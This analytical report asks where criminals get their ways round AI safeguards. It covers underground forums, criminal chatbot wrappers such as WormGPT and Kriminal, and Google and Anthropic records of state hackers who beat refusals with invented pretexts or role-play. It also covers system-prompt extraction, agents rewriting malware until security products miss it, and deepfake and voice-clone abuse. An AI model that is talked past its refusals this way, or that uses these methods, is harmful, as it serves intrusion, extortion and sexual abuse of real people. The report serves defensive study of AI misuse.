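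Suppose a fraudster earns $300 a week for ten hours' work, or $30 an hour. If their jailbreak stops working every week and takes five hours to replace, their pay falls to $20 an hour, and some people in that position will give up the scheme. Five hours would make no difference to a ransomware gang that expects $300,000 from one victim. Safeguards that force criminals to keep replacing their jailbreaks should therefore deter petty criminals much more than dangerous ones.

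The evidence for this effect is indirect, because the study recorded complaints and did not measure how much crime the safeguards prevented. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press release about the study, goes further and says guardrails are "having significant effects in reducing harm". This may be true, but forums would also be full of complaints if skilled criminals had good jailbreaks and kept them private so that developers wouldn't patch them. The finding is more credible because the researchers are generally critical of AI companies and had no obvious reason to want to find that the companies' safeguards work. They remark that the result may seem surprising in a critical paper.

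Forum prices may offer a way to measure the effect of weaker safeguards. Some members charge for sexual images that mainstream tools refuse to make, and the price should fall if the safeguards get weaker, because customers could then make the images themselves.

### The first half of 2026

The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added about 77,000 threads, at roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. Some of that increase could come from changes in what the archive collected.

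The biggest change was that forum members began using Claude widely to write code, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results from it, and others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Members also reported falling prices for software work, and in one typical discussion of personal finances they mentioned low-paid manual jobs to top up their income from fraud.

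People still wanted jailbreaks, but the methods had become more elaborate. One method required models from two companies and specialised software. Scams also increased, particularly fake offers of cheap Claude access. A beginner who went to a forum in 2026 looking for easy access to a model had a good chance of being scammed.

The researchers closely read only 575 threads from the extended collection, 548 of them chosen by an AI classifier. They say this selection method exaggerates how much people talk about coding. But a separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the growth in Claude's use is probably real, even if the sample makes Claude look more dominant than it was.

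### WormGPT and the first criminal chatbots

Someone who can't find a working jailbreak can pay someone else to find one. When a jailbreak stops working, a seller can replace it once for hundreds of customers and spread the expense among them. If the products work, this could undo much of the deterrent effect that Hughes and colleagues describe.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied this market in 2023, its first year. The researchers counted 212 malicious services that ran on eight underlying models. Only 14 were for sale, in 25 adverts found among 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can give a chatbot custom instructions and share it. The researchers used a text filter to flag free chatbots by their public description or prompt, then asked the flagged ones for malware, a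 phishing email or a scam website. They classed a chatbot as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer. This test doesn't show why someone made a chatbot, and many of the makers may have been hobbyists who wanted to share an unrestricted one.

The researchers tried to buy the 14 commercial products and obtained nine, two of them as free samples. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other WormGPT customers also complained of not receiving it. Two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses still received $28,325 from 84 payments in eight weeks. These payments are good evidence that criminals wanted an unrestricted chatbot, but they don't show that the buyers received one.

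The sellers whose products did work had built very little themselves. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed their customers' requests to older OpenAI models that rarely refused, so they did not need a jailbreak. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, both products stopped working, as did a third called DarkGPT. By March only four of the nine products the researchers had obtained were still running, although 24 of the 25 adverts were still up. Counting adverts therefore exaggerates how many services a criminal can use.

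The working products weren't very good either. They generated 50 programs to attack two known flaws in a real piece of software. Only 22 of the programs compiled, and none of those broke in. The researchers also tried 39 programs on a training system with deliberately simple weaknesses, and seven succeeded. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. They couldn't see the senders' addresses, and today's models write far better, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

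Lin and colleagues also compared the products' output with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages and found no close matches. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the products, because 71 emails is a tiny sample and a chatbot words each email differently.

WormGPT's creator closed it in 2023. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), sellers now use the well-known name for copycats that share no code with the original. Many are wrappers, which are websites or apps that add a jailbreak to the customer's request and send it to someone else's model. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two such tools, one using xAI's Grok and the other Mistral's Mixtral. Rapid7 found that criminals could also buy collections of prompts, altered open-weight models and stolen accounts, and that many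 of the services were short-lived or fraudulent.

In a 2024 forum post that Hughes and colleagues reproduce, the sellers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot complained about their press coverage and said that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They wrote that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak.

### Traces of hobbyist prompts

EscapeGPT, one of the 2023 products, cost about $65 a month and seems to have used a hobbyist's jailbreak. Its web traffic contained the model name GPT-3.5 and a label for a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues extracted some of the product's hidden instructions and found a similar prompt on Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's public website. Both texts told the model to play the same villain, and the seller's trading name resembled a phrase in the public prompt.

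This is strong evidence that the two prompts had a common source. The seller may not have taken its prompt from Jailbreak Chat, because Albert collected prompts that were already circulating. But EscapeGPT customers were probably paying $65 a month for something close to a prompt that was free on a hobbyist site.

The evidence from the free chatbots is weaker. Lin and colleagues recovered 52 jailbreak prompts that the chatbots' makers had hidden, and the prompts' ten most characteristic words included "dan", the name of the hobbyists' most famous jailbreak. Hobbyist prompts had clearly spread to these chatbots, but if hobbyists made many of the chatbots, this mostly shows hobbyists copying one another.

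More recent evidence shows how quickly public material can reach a criminal forum. On 9 April 2026, somebody on X described a program for disguising malware and linked to its code. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that the administrator of a criminal forum posted an almost identical description the next day. The program was not a jailbreak, but the timing and similar wording are what we would expect if people on criminal forums were copying from public posts.

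The launch of Claude Fable 5, which Pliny soon claimed to have jailbroken, is harder to interpret. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a Russian-speaking member of the criminal forum ReHub said on 10 June, the day after the release, that he had extracted the model's system prompt and got around some of its restrictions. He shared a demonstration and a file with the full method. On another forum, Exploit, a user asked whether anyone had tested the jailbreak and mentioned that people were selling cheap jailbreak prompts on Telegram, though ZeroFox found offers there only for older models.

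The ReHub user might have adapted something he had seen in public, or he might have started work as soon as the model came out, as Pliny did. One day is too short to tell which happened without comparing the two texts. Fraudsters also may not need hobbyists to teach them, because they have relevant experience of their own. One forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues described jailbreaking as ordinary social engineering, or manipulating people into giving something away, with an AI as the target.

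### Kriminal, Luciferus and Trim

Three products that security companies found in 2026 look more capable than those of 2023. One of them, Kriminal, costs $12.99 to $99 a month and is sold on an ordinary website that Google indexes. It offers a chatbot with no restrictions, help with writing attack code, and searches for personal information. Its sellers told members of a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of another company's model.

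The website's code contradicts them. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the code names xAI's Grok as the main model and lists the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. The code also names services that supply models from Mistral and Meta. The sellers also offer Claude, but the code doesn't show how they get access to it. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4, although the code lists versions of Grok 3. The chatbot also revealed instructions telling the underlying model to ignore its restrictions.

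ThreatDown has good evidence that Kriminal is a wrapper around Grok, but much less evidence that it matters to criminals. Kriminal's website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which nobody has verified. Even if both figures are right, they come to about eight messages per user, and at ten cents a message the total would be worth $1,840. ThreatDown doesn't identify a victim or a crime, and it doesn't trace where the jailbreak text came from. The part it quotes is a stock formula that both hobbyists and criminals have used for years, so the wording doesn't show its source.

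Luciferus, an uncensored AI sold on the hacking forum Exploit, competes with jailbreaks. Its seller advertised it there on 24 August 2026 for $35 to $75 a month, while its website listed different plans starting at $22. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos, the security company that found the advert, couldn't confirm this. It suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus is a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

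Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works. If the seller uses an open-weight model, customers don't have to worry that it will suddenly stop working. There is no sign that the seller copied a hobbyist's jailbreak. He might have used a hobbyist's retrained version of Qwen, but nobody has identified the exact model.

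The third seller, a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim, began by posting six ways to get past Claude Opus's safeguards. He also listed other models to try if these failed and told readers where to buy a stolen or resold Claude key for $4. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates this first post to 13 March 2026, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. Another member replied in detail that the methods worked. On 21 June Trim announced a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, using Claude Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model called GLM-5 alongside 14 conventional scanning programs.

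Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, calls this a commercial product, but he reports no sales, and the announcement offered free access to the first 50 testers and invited partners to help make money from it. His account of what the tool can do comes from Trim's own posts. The tool includes 14 ordinary scanners, so it is unclear how much of the work the jailbroken model does.

Trim presented the six methods as his own and said that his income depended on them. If that is true, he was a criminal teaching other criminals, without hobbyists' involvement. He also claimed that the tool's instructions to Claude came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. He could have got the prompt from Pliny, from the ReHub user or from Anthropic's own published prompts. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because he regards the system prompt as the main thing that keeps Fable 5 from helping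 criminals. This seems exaggerated, because trained refusals and classifiers keep working when an attacker knows the prompt, and Trim's tool used a different model.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, which they acknowledge leaves out invitation-only groups and the larger professional gangs. Successful criminals may also stay quiet. But the researchers argue that if AI tools were making people much better at hacking, somebody would still be selling guides and services based on them, as forum members have done with every other useful technique.

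That is a reasonable argument, and products such as Trim's could be the start of such a market. Kriminal and Luciferus came to light only after the study's data ended. But forums also had plenty of criminal chatbots for sale in 2023, and most were useless or fraudulent. Repeat payments would be a better sign of success, and the cryptocurrency records that revealed WormGPT's income could show whether buyers of newer products renew their subscriptions.

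Security companies have the opposite bias, because frightening discoveries help them sell protection. ThreatDown's article about Kriminal ends with an advert for a longer report that warns readers they have six months to prepare. Companies therefore have a reason to choose dramatic cases and describe them dramatically, but facts that others can check, such as the supplier names in Kriminal's code, are less open to doubt. Their investigations reliably establish that these products exist but are weak evidence of how much crime the products cause.

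Findings from Talos, Cisco's security research group, directly challenge the forum study. In 2026 Talos analysed prompts that malicious users had typed into AI coding tools and carelessly left behind. Most of these users had got the models to help without a sophisticated jailbreak, often just by claiming a legitimate purpose. Talos concluded that safeguards had provided little protection.

Both studies could be right about the people they observed. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves a very short record for Talos to find, but may well be more visible on a forum because people complain there when they don't get the code they want. The requests probably differed too. A programmer who asks for one component at a time can sound like any other customer, whereas a novice who wants a chatbot to do anything illegal is asking for what the safeguards are built to refuse. The studies agree about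 skill, since Talos also found that novices got limited results and experts gained a great deal.

The Talos records are more useful than the sales pitches for judging whether criminals copy public jailbreaks. People who can get help by inventing an excuse don't need a prompt from Reddit, and AI helps the experts among them most. The clearest case of a seller using a hobbyist's jailbreak is still EscapeGPT, from 2023. Public jailbreaks may have become less useful to criminals since then because they stop working so quickly, while open-weight models and stolen accounts have become easier to get. Or sellers may still copy hobbyists' prompts but reword them enough to hide it. Sales pitches and forum gossip can't show whether professional groups use public jailbreaks, but AI companies have published records of attacks by some of those groups.

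## What do records of real attacks show about where the techniques came from?

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is the most direct test of whether professional hackers copy public jailbreaks. The company's security analysts examined what government-backed hackers and propagandists had typed into its chatbot, Gemini. They had tracked these groups for years, so they didn't have to guess from the prompts alone which users were malicious. They found hacking groups from more than 20 countries, with those from Iran and China using Gemini most.

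Some of the hackers did try public jailbreaks, pasting in a prompt that was already circulating and adding their own request at the end, such as one for ransomware. Google found only "a handful of cases", and none of the prompts got past Gemini's safeguards. In one case, Gemini gave one group innocuous code for converting text from one format to another, but refused to rewrite it in a different programming language. The same group pasted in another public jailbreak and asked for a program to carry out DDoS attacks, but gave up when Gemini refused.

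Google links to a page in Pliny the Liberator's collection as an example of a public jailbreak, but the link doesn't show that any of the hackers used his prompts. Google's finding does show that state-backed hackers sometimes copy public jailbreaks, and it suggests that copying helped them little.

Google was judging its own product, though, and may have missed some successes. A famous prompt is easier for developers to block and for analysts to identify as a copy. If a hacker reworded one and it worked, the analysts might not have noticed where it came from.

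The groups didn't need a jailbreak for most of what they wanted. The Iranian group APT42, which accounted for over 30% of Iranian hackers' use of Gemini, researched defence experts, translated text and polished material for phishing emails. North Koreans used Gemini to research jobs and draft cover letters, probably to help their government secretly place workers in Western companies. A chatbot can't easily tell such an applicant from anyone else looking for a programming job.

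### From pasted prompts to invented excuses

In later investigations, Google found hackers making up their own ways around refusals, with more success. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from the company's threat intelligence group, describes a China-linked group that broke into a computer and then asked Gemini to find weaknesses on it. Gemini refused, but provided useful information after the group gave an innocent reason for asking. The group used the same excuse when asking for help with phishing and with tools for controlling hacked websites.

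This is the clearest record of attackers finding a technique on their own, because it shows the refusal, the excuse the hackers then gave, and how the group kept using what had worked. They could have read about the excuse somewhere, since it isn't very original. But if they had already copied a technique, they would probably have used it from the start.

An Iranian group known as MuddyWater also met refusals while using Gemini to develop malware, and tried giving several innocent-sounding reasons for its requests, apparently with mixed results. The group asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the whole campaign.

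In June 2025 Google found that the Russian group APT28 was using malware that queried a language model during attacks on Ukraine. It was the first such malware Google had seen in a live operation. The model was a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and the hackers probably used stolen credentials to access it through a hosting service. The malware prompted the model for commands to list information about the infected computer and copy its documents. An IT department might request the same commands to make a backup, so the prompts contained little that would trigger a refusal.

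Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes more hackers who invented false roles and stories. One state-backed group, UNC2814, wrote a story to fit the specific routers and other devices in which it was looking for flaws. Role-play has been common on jailbreak forums since DAN, so the general idea may have come from hobbyists, but the details were the group's own. The makers of the Android malware PROMPTSPY also included an innocent role in its requests to Gemini. The malware sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, and Gemini works out where to tap.

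Other hackers asked for things that hardly looked suspicious. APT27, a China-linked group, used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a fleet of network devices. The group probably wanted to use the devices to disguise where its attacks came from, but a phone company might need similar software.

In the same report, Google identified what it believes is the first attack program written with AI for a previously unknown software flaw. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale to get around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but Google may have stopped the attack before it began. Google was highly confident that AI had helped, partly because the code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. It didn't believe the model was Gemini, but nobody has named the model, so there is no way to tell whether the criminals had to jailbreak it.

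Hackers also used public material other than jailbreaks. A suspected China-linked group used Hexstrike and Strix, two publicly available tools that let AI agents plan and run security tests, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Google also saw hackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 old software flaws, packaged for use with Claude. A jailbreak only stops a model from refusing, but these tools and records made the hackers' models better at finding weaknesses. They are useful to defenders too.

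By the autumn of 2026, Google was describing attacks carried out mostly by AI agents. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers that year used agents to break into a cloud computing resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. In November, Google warned that hackers were using autonomous systems to work out which flaws software updates had fixed and build attacks on those flaws. But Mancini's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (2026), a news story for The Hill, quotes the company's chief threat analyst as saying the attacks don't use "groundbreaking methods". They exploit flaws that people haven't fixed, only faster and on a larger scale.

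### Two attacks with Claude in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and demand money for it. The attack affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the hacker took health and financial records and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If the hacker used a technique to overcome Claude's refusals, its source is unclear.

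More is known about the technique in the second case, which Anthropic disclosed that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group backed by the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The hackers misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and it then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

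The deception resembled the excuses that Google had found, but on a larger scale. A lie about the purpose of the work can last a whole campaign because it doesn't depend on particular wording that a developer can block. It also gives an agent a consistent reason to carry out each step, which may matter more in a long attack than getting one forbidden answer.

### The most serious cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Their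 agents checked whether security products could detect the malware, then rewrote it until the products couldn't.

Anthropic also found several criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One criminal broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking member of the network had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code.

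A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. At least two members were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group also ran agents that searched security products for unknown flaws while its members were away, and in one month the agents found more than a dozen possible flaws.

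Two of the attackers worked mostly alone. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and individuals connected with European politics, including parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. The activist then used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. The other, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data. This criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

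Anthropic also details nine propaganda operations. In one, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station. When Claude pointed out that a system for scoring staff was politically biased, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In another operation, a French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake local news sites. Hardly any real readers seem to have responded to them.

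Much less is known about how the hackers overcame Claude's refusals than about what they stole. Claude may often not have refused, because an agent given a working password and told to find customer records may have no sign that the password is stolen. Security testers give agents similar instructions every day.

The attackers may also have chosen models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic found only one misuse of Fable or Mythos models in these cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The rest involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. This fits the idea that attackers would rather use an adequate model than jailbreak the best one. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about a quarter of the nine months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds.

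### How the cases divide

The table sorts the 21 cases described above by where the attackers got their method for bypassing the model's safeguards. "Devised by the attacker" means they adapted their requests to their own purpose, with no known public source. "No bypass needed" is a judgment based on how ordinary the requests were.

| Source of the technique | Who | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
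| Copied from a public community | State-backed group using public jailbreaks on Gemini | The jailbreaks failed | Google |
| Devised by the attacker | China-linked group that gave an excuse after a refusal | Gemini helped it plan attacks | Google |
| Devised by the attacker | MuddyWater, Iran | Mixed results, and it exposed its own server | Google |
| Devised by the attacker | UNC2814, state-backed | Looked for flaws in routers and other devices | Google |
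| Devised by the attacker | Makers of PROMPTSPY | Malware that can operate a victim's phone | Google |
| Devised by the attacker | Chinese state-backed spies, 2025 | About 30 targets and a few break-ins | Paul, Weiss |
| Devised by the attacker | Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Daily radio propaganda | Anthropic |
| No bypass needed | APT42, Iran | Phishing material and research on targets | Google |
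| No bypass needed | North Korean job applicants | Cover letters and job research | Google |
| No bypass needed | APT28, Russia | Malware that copied documents in Ukraine | Google |
| No bypass needed | APT27, China | Software that probably helps hide attacks | Google |
| No bypass needed | French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for fake news sites | Anthropic |
| Unknown | Extortionist, 2025 | At least 17 organisations affected | The Japan Times |
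| Unknown | Criminals with an attack on an unknown flaw | Google may have prevented the attack | Google |
| Unknown | Suspected China-linked group using public agent tools | Two Asian companies targeted | Google |
| Unknown | Attackers who stole login details in under six hours | Mass theft | ITPro |
| Unknown | Russian spies, 2026 | More than 20 targets, with drone technology and identity records stolen | Anthropic |
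| Unknown | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Theft of customer data, followed by extortion | Anthropic |
| Unknown | Chinese-speaking group that included students | About fifty targets, with personal data stolen | Anthropic |
| Unknown | Russian-speaking extortionist | 26 gigabytes stolen and about thirty AI companies attacked | Anthropic |
| Unknown | French-speaking activist | 42 targets and at least 14 break-ins | Anthropic |

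Only one case involved a jailbreak that the attackers are known to have copied, and it failed. In six cases the attackers devised their own approach, and in five they apparently didn't need a jailbreak. These eleven cases are consistent with attackers arriving independently of the online communities. The source of the technique is unknown in the other nine cases, which include most of the attacks that did serious damage.

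Copying would account for 10 of the 21 cases (48%) if all nine of those attackers had used copied jailbreaks, and for one (5%) if none of them had. This range applies only to these cases, not to attacks in general. It also assumes that the six attackers who devised an approach didn't get the basic idea from a forum. Comparing texts would rarely show whether they did, because a simple excuse is so easy to think of independently.

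There is clearer evidence that attackers took tools from the public. In at least three of the nine unknown cases, they used publicly available agent tools for attacks. Anthropic says such tools provide much of the machinery that the Chinese spies had to build themselves in 2025. Counting these cases as copying would raise the total from one to four, but it would answer a different question, because the tools came from security software developers rather than jailbreak forums.

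Stolen access also helped attackers. APT28 probably used stolen credentials, and three of the 2026 attackers or groups used stolen keys that belonged to Claude customers. The activist used only stolen keys for a month. A model can still refuse requests made with a stolen key, but those requests are mixed with the customer's own, which makes it much harder for a developer to spot the attacker by monitoring accounts.

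### What the companies leave out

Google and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, and their choices probably make copying look rarer than it is. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, which would exclude someone who pasted a Reddit prompt into Claude and asked for a virus. Google's 2025 study of jailbreak attempts concentrated on government-backed groups, which have skilled staff and need other people's prompts less than beginners do.

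Each company also has records mainly of its own users. An attacker who fails with Gemini and then succeeds with the same prompt on another product would appear in Google's records only as a failure. Google discovered APT28's use of Qwen by examining the malware, but attackers who use a downloaded model only to prepare an attack may leave no evidence that they used it. Police and court records haven't supplied the missing information. The accounts of the teenagers arrested in Japan don't mention a jailbreak from a public forum, and Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 centres on stolen keys.

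Critics have doubted the companies' accounts more generally. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. Critics of the 2025 espionage account had pointed out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses or malware fingerprints, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers.

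The 2026 report does better on this point because it includes server addresses, web domains, malware names and aliases. Outside sources also support some of it. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel wifi attacks that the Russian spies used to infect guests' devices, and investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group gave Anthropic the tip about the radio station. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

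This support helps confirm that the attacks happened, but outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for what Claude did. Some reports of harm also rely on the criminals' boasts, such as a claim that they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic's judgment that these campaigns would once have required teams of skilled people is plausible, but Anthropic has no comparison with the same attackers working without AI.

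The companies' incentives also affect what they publish. A company can advertise how capable its model is by reporting a dramatic attack, and Google's November warning also promoted its own AI security product. But no company gains by announcing that a free prompt from Reddit defeated its safeguards, so the lack of such announcements is weak evidence that this never happens.

The companies could answer the question fairly easily. They hold the prompts from accounts they have banned for hacking or fraud, and anyone can download large collections of public jailbreaks. They could count how many of those accounts used a prompt that closely matches a public jailbreak, then check whether it worked and whether the jailbreak was public before the account used it. The count would miss heavily reworded prompts, but it would include the ordinary offenders who are missing from the published cases. The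 companies could also release it without revealing any prompts.

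## When did playful use of image and voice tools become abuse?

A fake nude is harmful as soon as someone makes it, whereas a hacker who gets past a chatbot's refusals still has to break into something. Making a fake nude also takes very little skill. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that works from an ordinary portrait, asks for an email address and gives away the first few pictures.

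The incentives also differ, because a data thief has good reason to keep quiet, while people who make sexual fakes often post them to win approval. Each post adds to the harm. The victim is usually one person with no security staff, who may not know that the picture exists. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about the making or sharing of sexual images without consent, which found distress, isolation and social rupture.

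### The deepfakes subreddit and the apps that followed

In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Others joined a new subreddit, r/deepfakes, to share their own videos and help one another with the software. In January 2018 one member released a desktop program that automated much of the work. Reddit banned the forum on 7 February 2018, when it had about 90,000 members.

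The forum's members had no safeguards to get past because they were running free software on their own computers. Some used it for jokes, such as putting Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in. But the women in the pornographic videos had not consented to them, so the forum was abusive from the start.

A website called MrDeepFakes took over much of the activity. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). It closed in May 2025. Face-swapping software was still hard to use in the site's early years, so a fairly small number of skilled people made the videos.

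Undressing apps let people make fake nudes without any skill. In June 2019 the news site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, a program that produced a fake nude from a photograph of a clothed woman. Its developer told Motherboard that he was a technology enthusiast who had also hoped to earn some money. He withdrew the program a day later, but copies kept circulating. He may be the closest example in this history of a hobbyist who moved into abuse, and he did so by selling what he had made, without changing his methods or joining a gang.

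Many other people have since done the same. Some services charge as little as six cents a picture, and Newswav's *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) puts downloads of such apps at more than 705 million worldwide. The number of abusers must be much smaller, because one person can download several apps and a download doesn't show how the app was used.

### Who people ask strangers to undress

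On one 4chan board, people post photographs and ask strangers to turn them into pornography. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of its threads from early 2026 and identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos. Their makers, whom users call "wizards", mostly post them for free. Sixty-one regular producers who used a consistent name supplied about a fifth of the material, and the busiest of them posted 780 items.

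Recognition appears to motivate some of these producers, and others use their free work to advertise paid commissions on Discord or Telegram. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, or refused to make pictures of celebrities. A requester who gave these details linked the picture to a real identity and told a stranger how they knew the woman.

About three-quarters of the 16,876 requests were about people who were not celebrities, as were 56% of the finished items. Cui and colleagues compare the 56% with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has spread from public figures to people's own social circles. Part of the increase probably comes from studying a different site, since MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities and this board has no such rule. The software that identified celebrities was also right only 88% of the time in a small test, but errors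 on that scale would still leave thousands of requests about ordinary people.

This board provides good evidence of copying, but people there copy software instead of prompts. Its threads led to 4,216 customised models. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexual, and 864 of those each reproduced a specific person. Of the 61 regular producers, 17 also gave technical advice. A single archive offered nearly all the sexual models, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once.

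People used open-weight models to make most of the material that the researchers could trace, and the researchers saw only a few jailbreaks of mainstream products. Blocking jailbreaks would therefore do little to reduce what people on this board produce.

### From celebrity voices to a fake president

ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023. A user could upload a recording of somebody speaking, type some text and hear it in that person's voice. Within days, 4chan users were posting clips of celebrities' voices saying hateful things, including one of an imitated Emma Watson voice reading from *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse on 30 January and then restricted cloning to paying customers, who are easier to identify.

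A year later, on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had been working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, had commissioned the call. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about it. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, and that making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

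ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording. In February 2024 the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices cover AI-generated voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025. Kramer has said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

The only public evidence linking the robocall to the 4chan pranks is that both used the same tool. Carpenter didn't need to borrow a technique, because the product was designed to imitate voices. Kramer may have learned what was possible from the pranks, but he could also have learned it from the company's advertising. The robocall seems to have arisen independently, and the year between the two events would be weak evidence that the pranks led to it.

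Carpenter's role is harder to classify. He said he hadn't known how Kramer would use the recording. If so, he was a performer who did a quick job for a client, and the plan to mislead voters was Kramer's. The payment requirement didn't stop either of them because the price was only a dollar.

### The game behind the Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post received more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before it was removed. X blocked searches for her name for several days.

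The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft's image tool, Designer. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, then found an earlier source on 4chan, where users had made a game of challenging one another to get past the filters of commercial image tools and posting the results. According to Graphika, Swift was not the public figure they targeted most often. Microsoft strengthened Designer's filters but said it had been unable to reproduce the explicit images, so the link to Designer is probable but not certain.

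The players resembled jailbreakers who compete to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot, but they won a round by making a sexual picture of a real woman.

A second group followed the 4chan players by reposting their finished pictures on X, which didn't require the players' technique. By the time Microsoft changed its filters, the pictures had already spread beyond its control. Six months later, the company found the Storm-2139 network using stolen keys to make abusive images with DALL-E, but its allegations don't connect that network with the 4chan game.

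### How Grok made it a public joke

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok, which has a public account on X, the ability to edit photographs. Users could then undress someone in a photograph without having to trick a filter. They could reply to a stranger's picture with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

Fontana and colleagues explain that before this, someone had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool, the photographs and the audience were all in one place. This removed the delay between making a picture and publishing it, when a user might have lost interest or had second thoughts.

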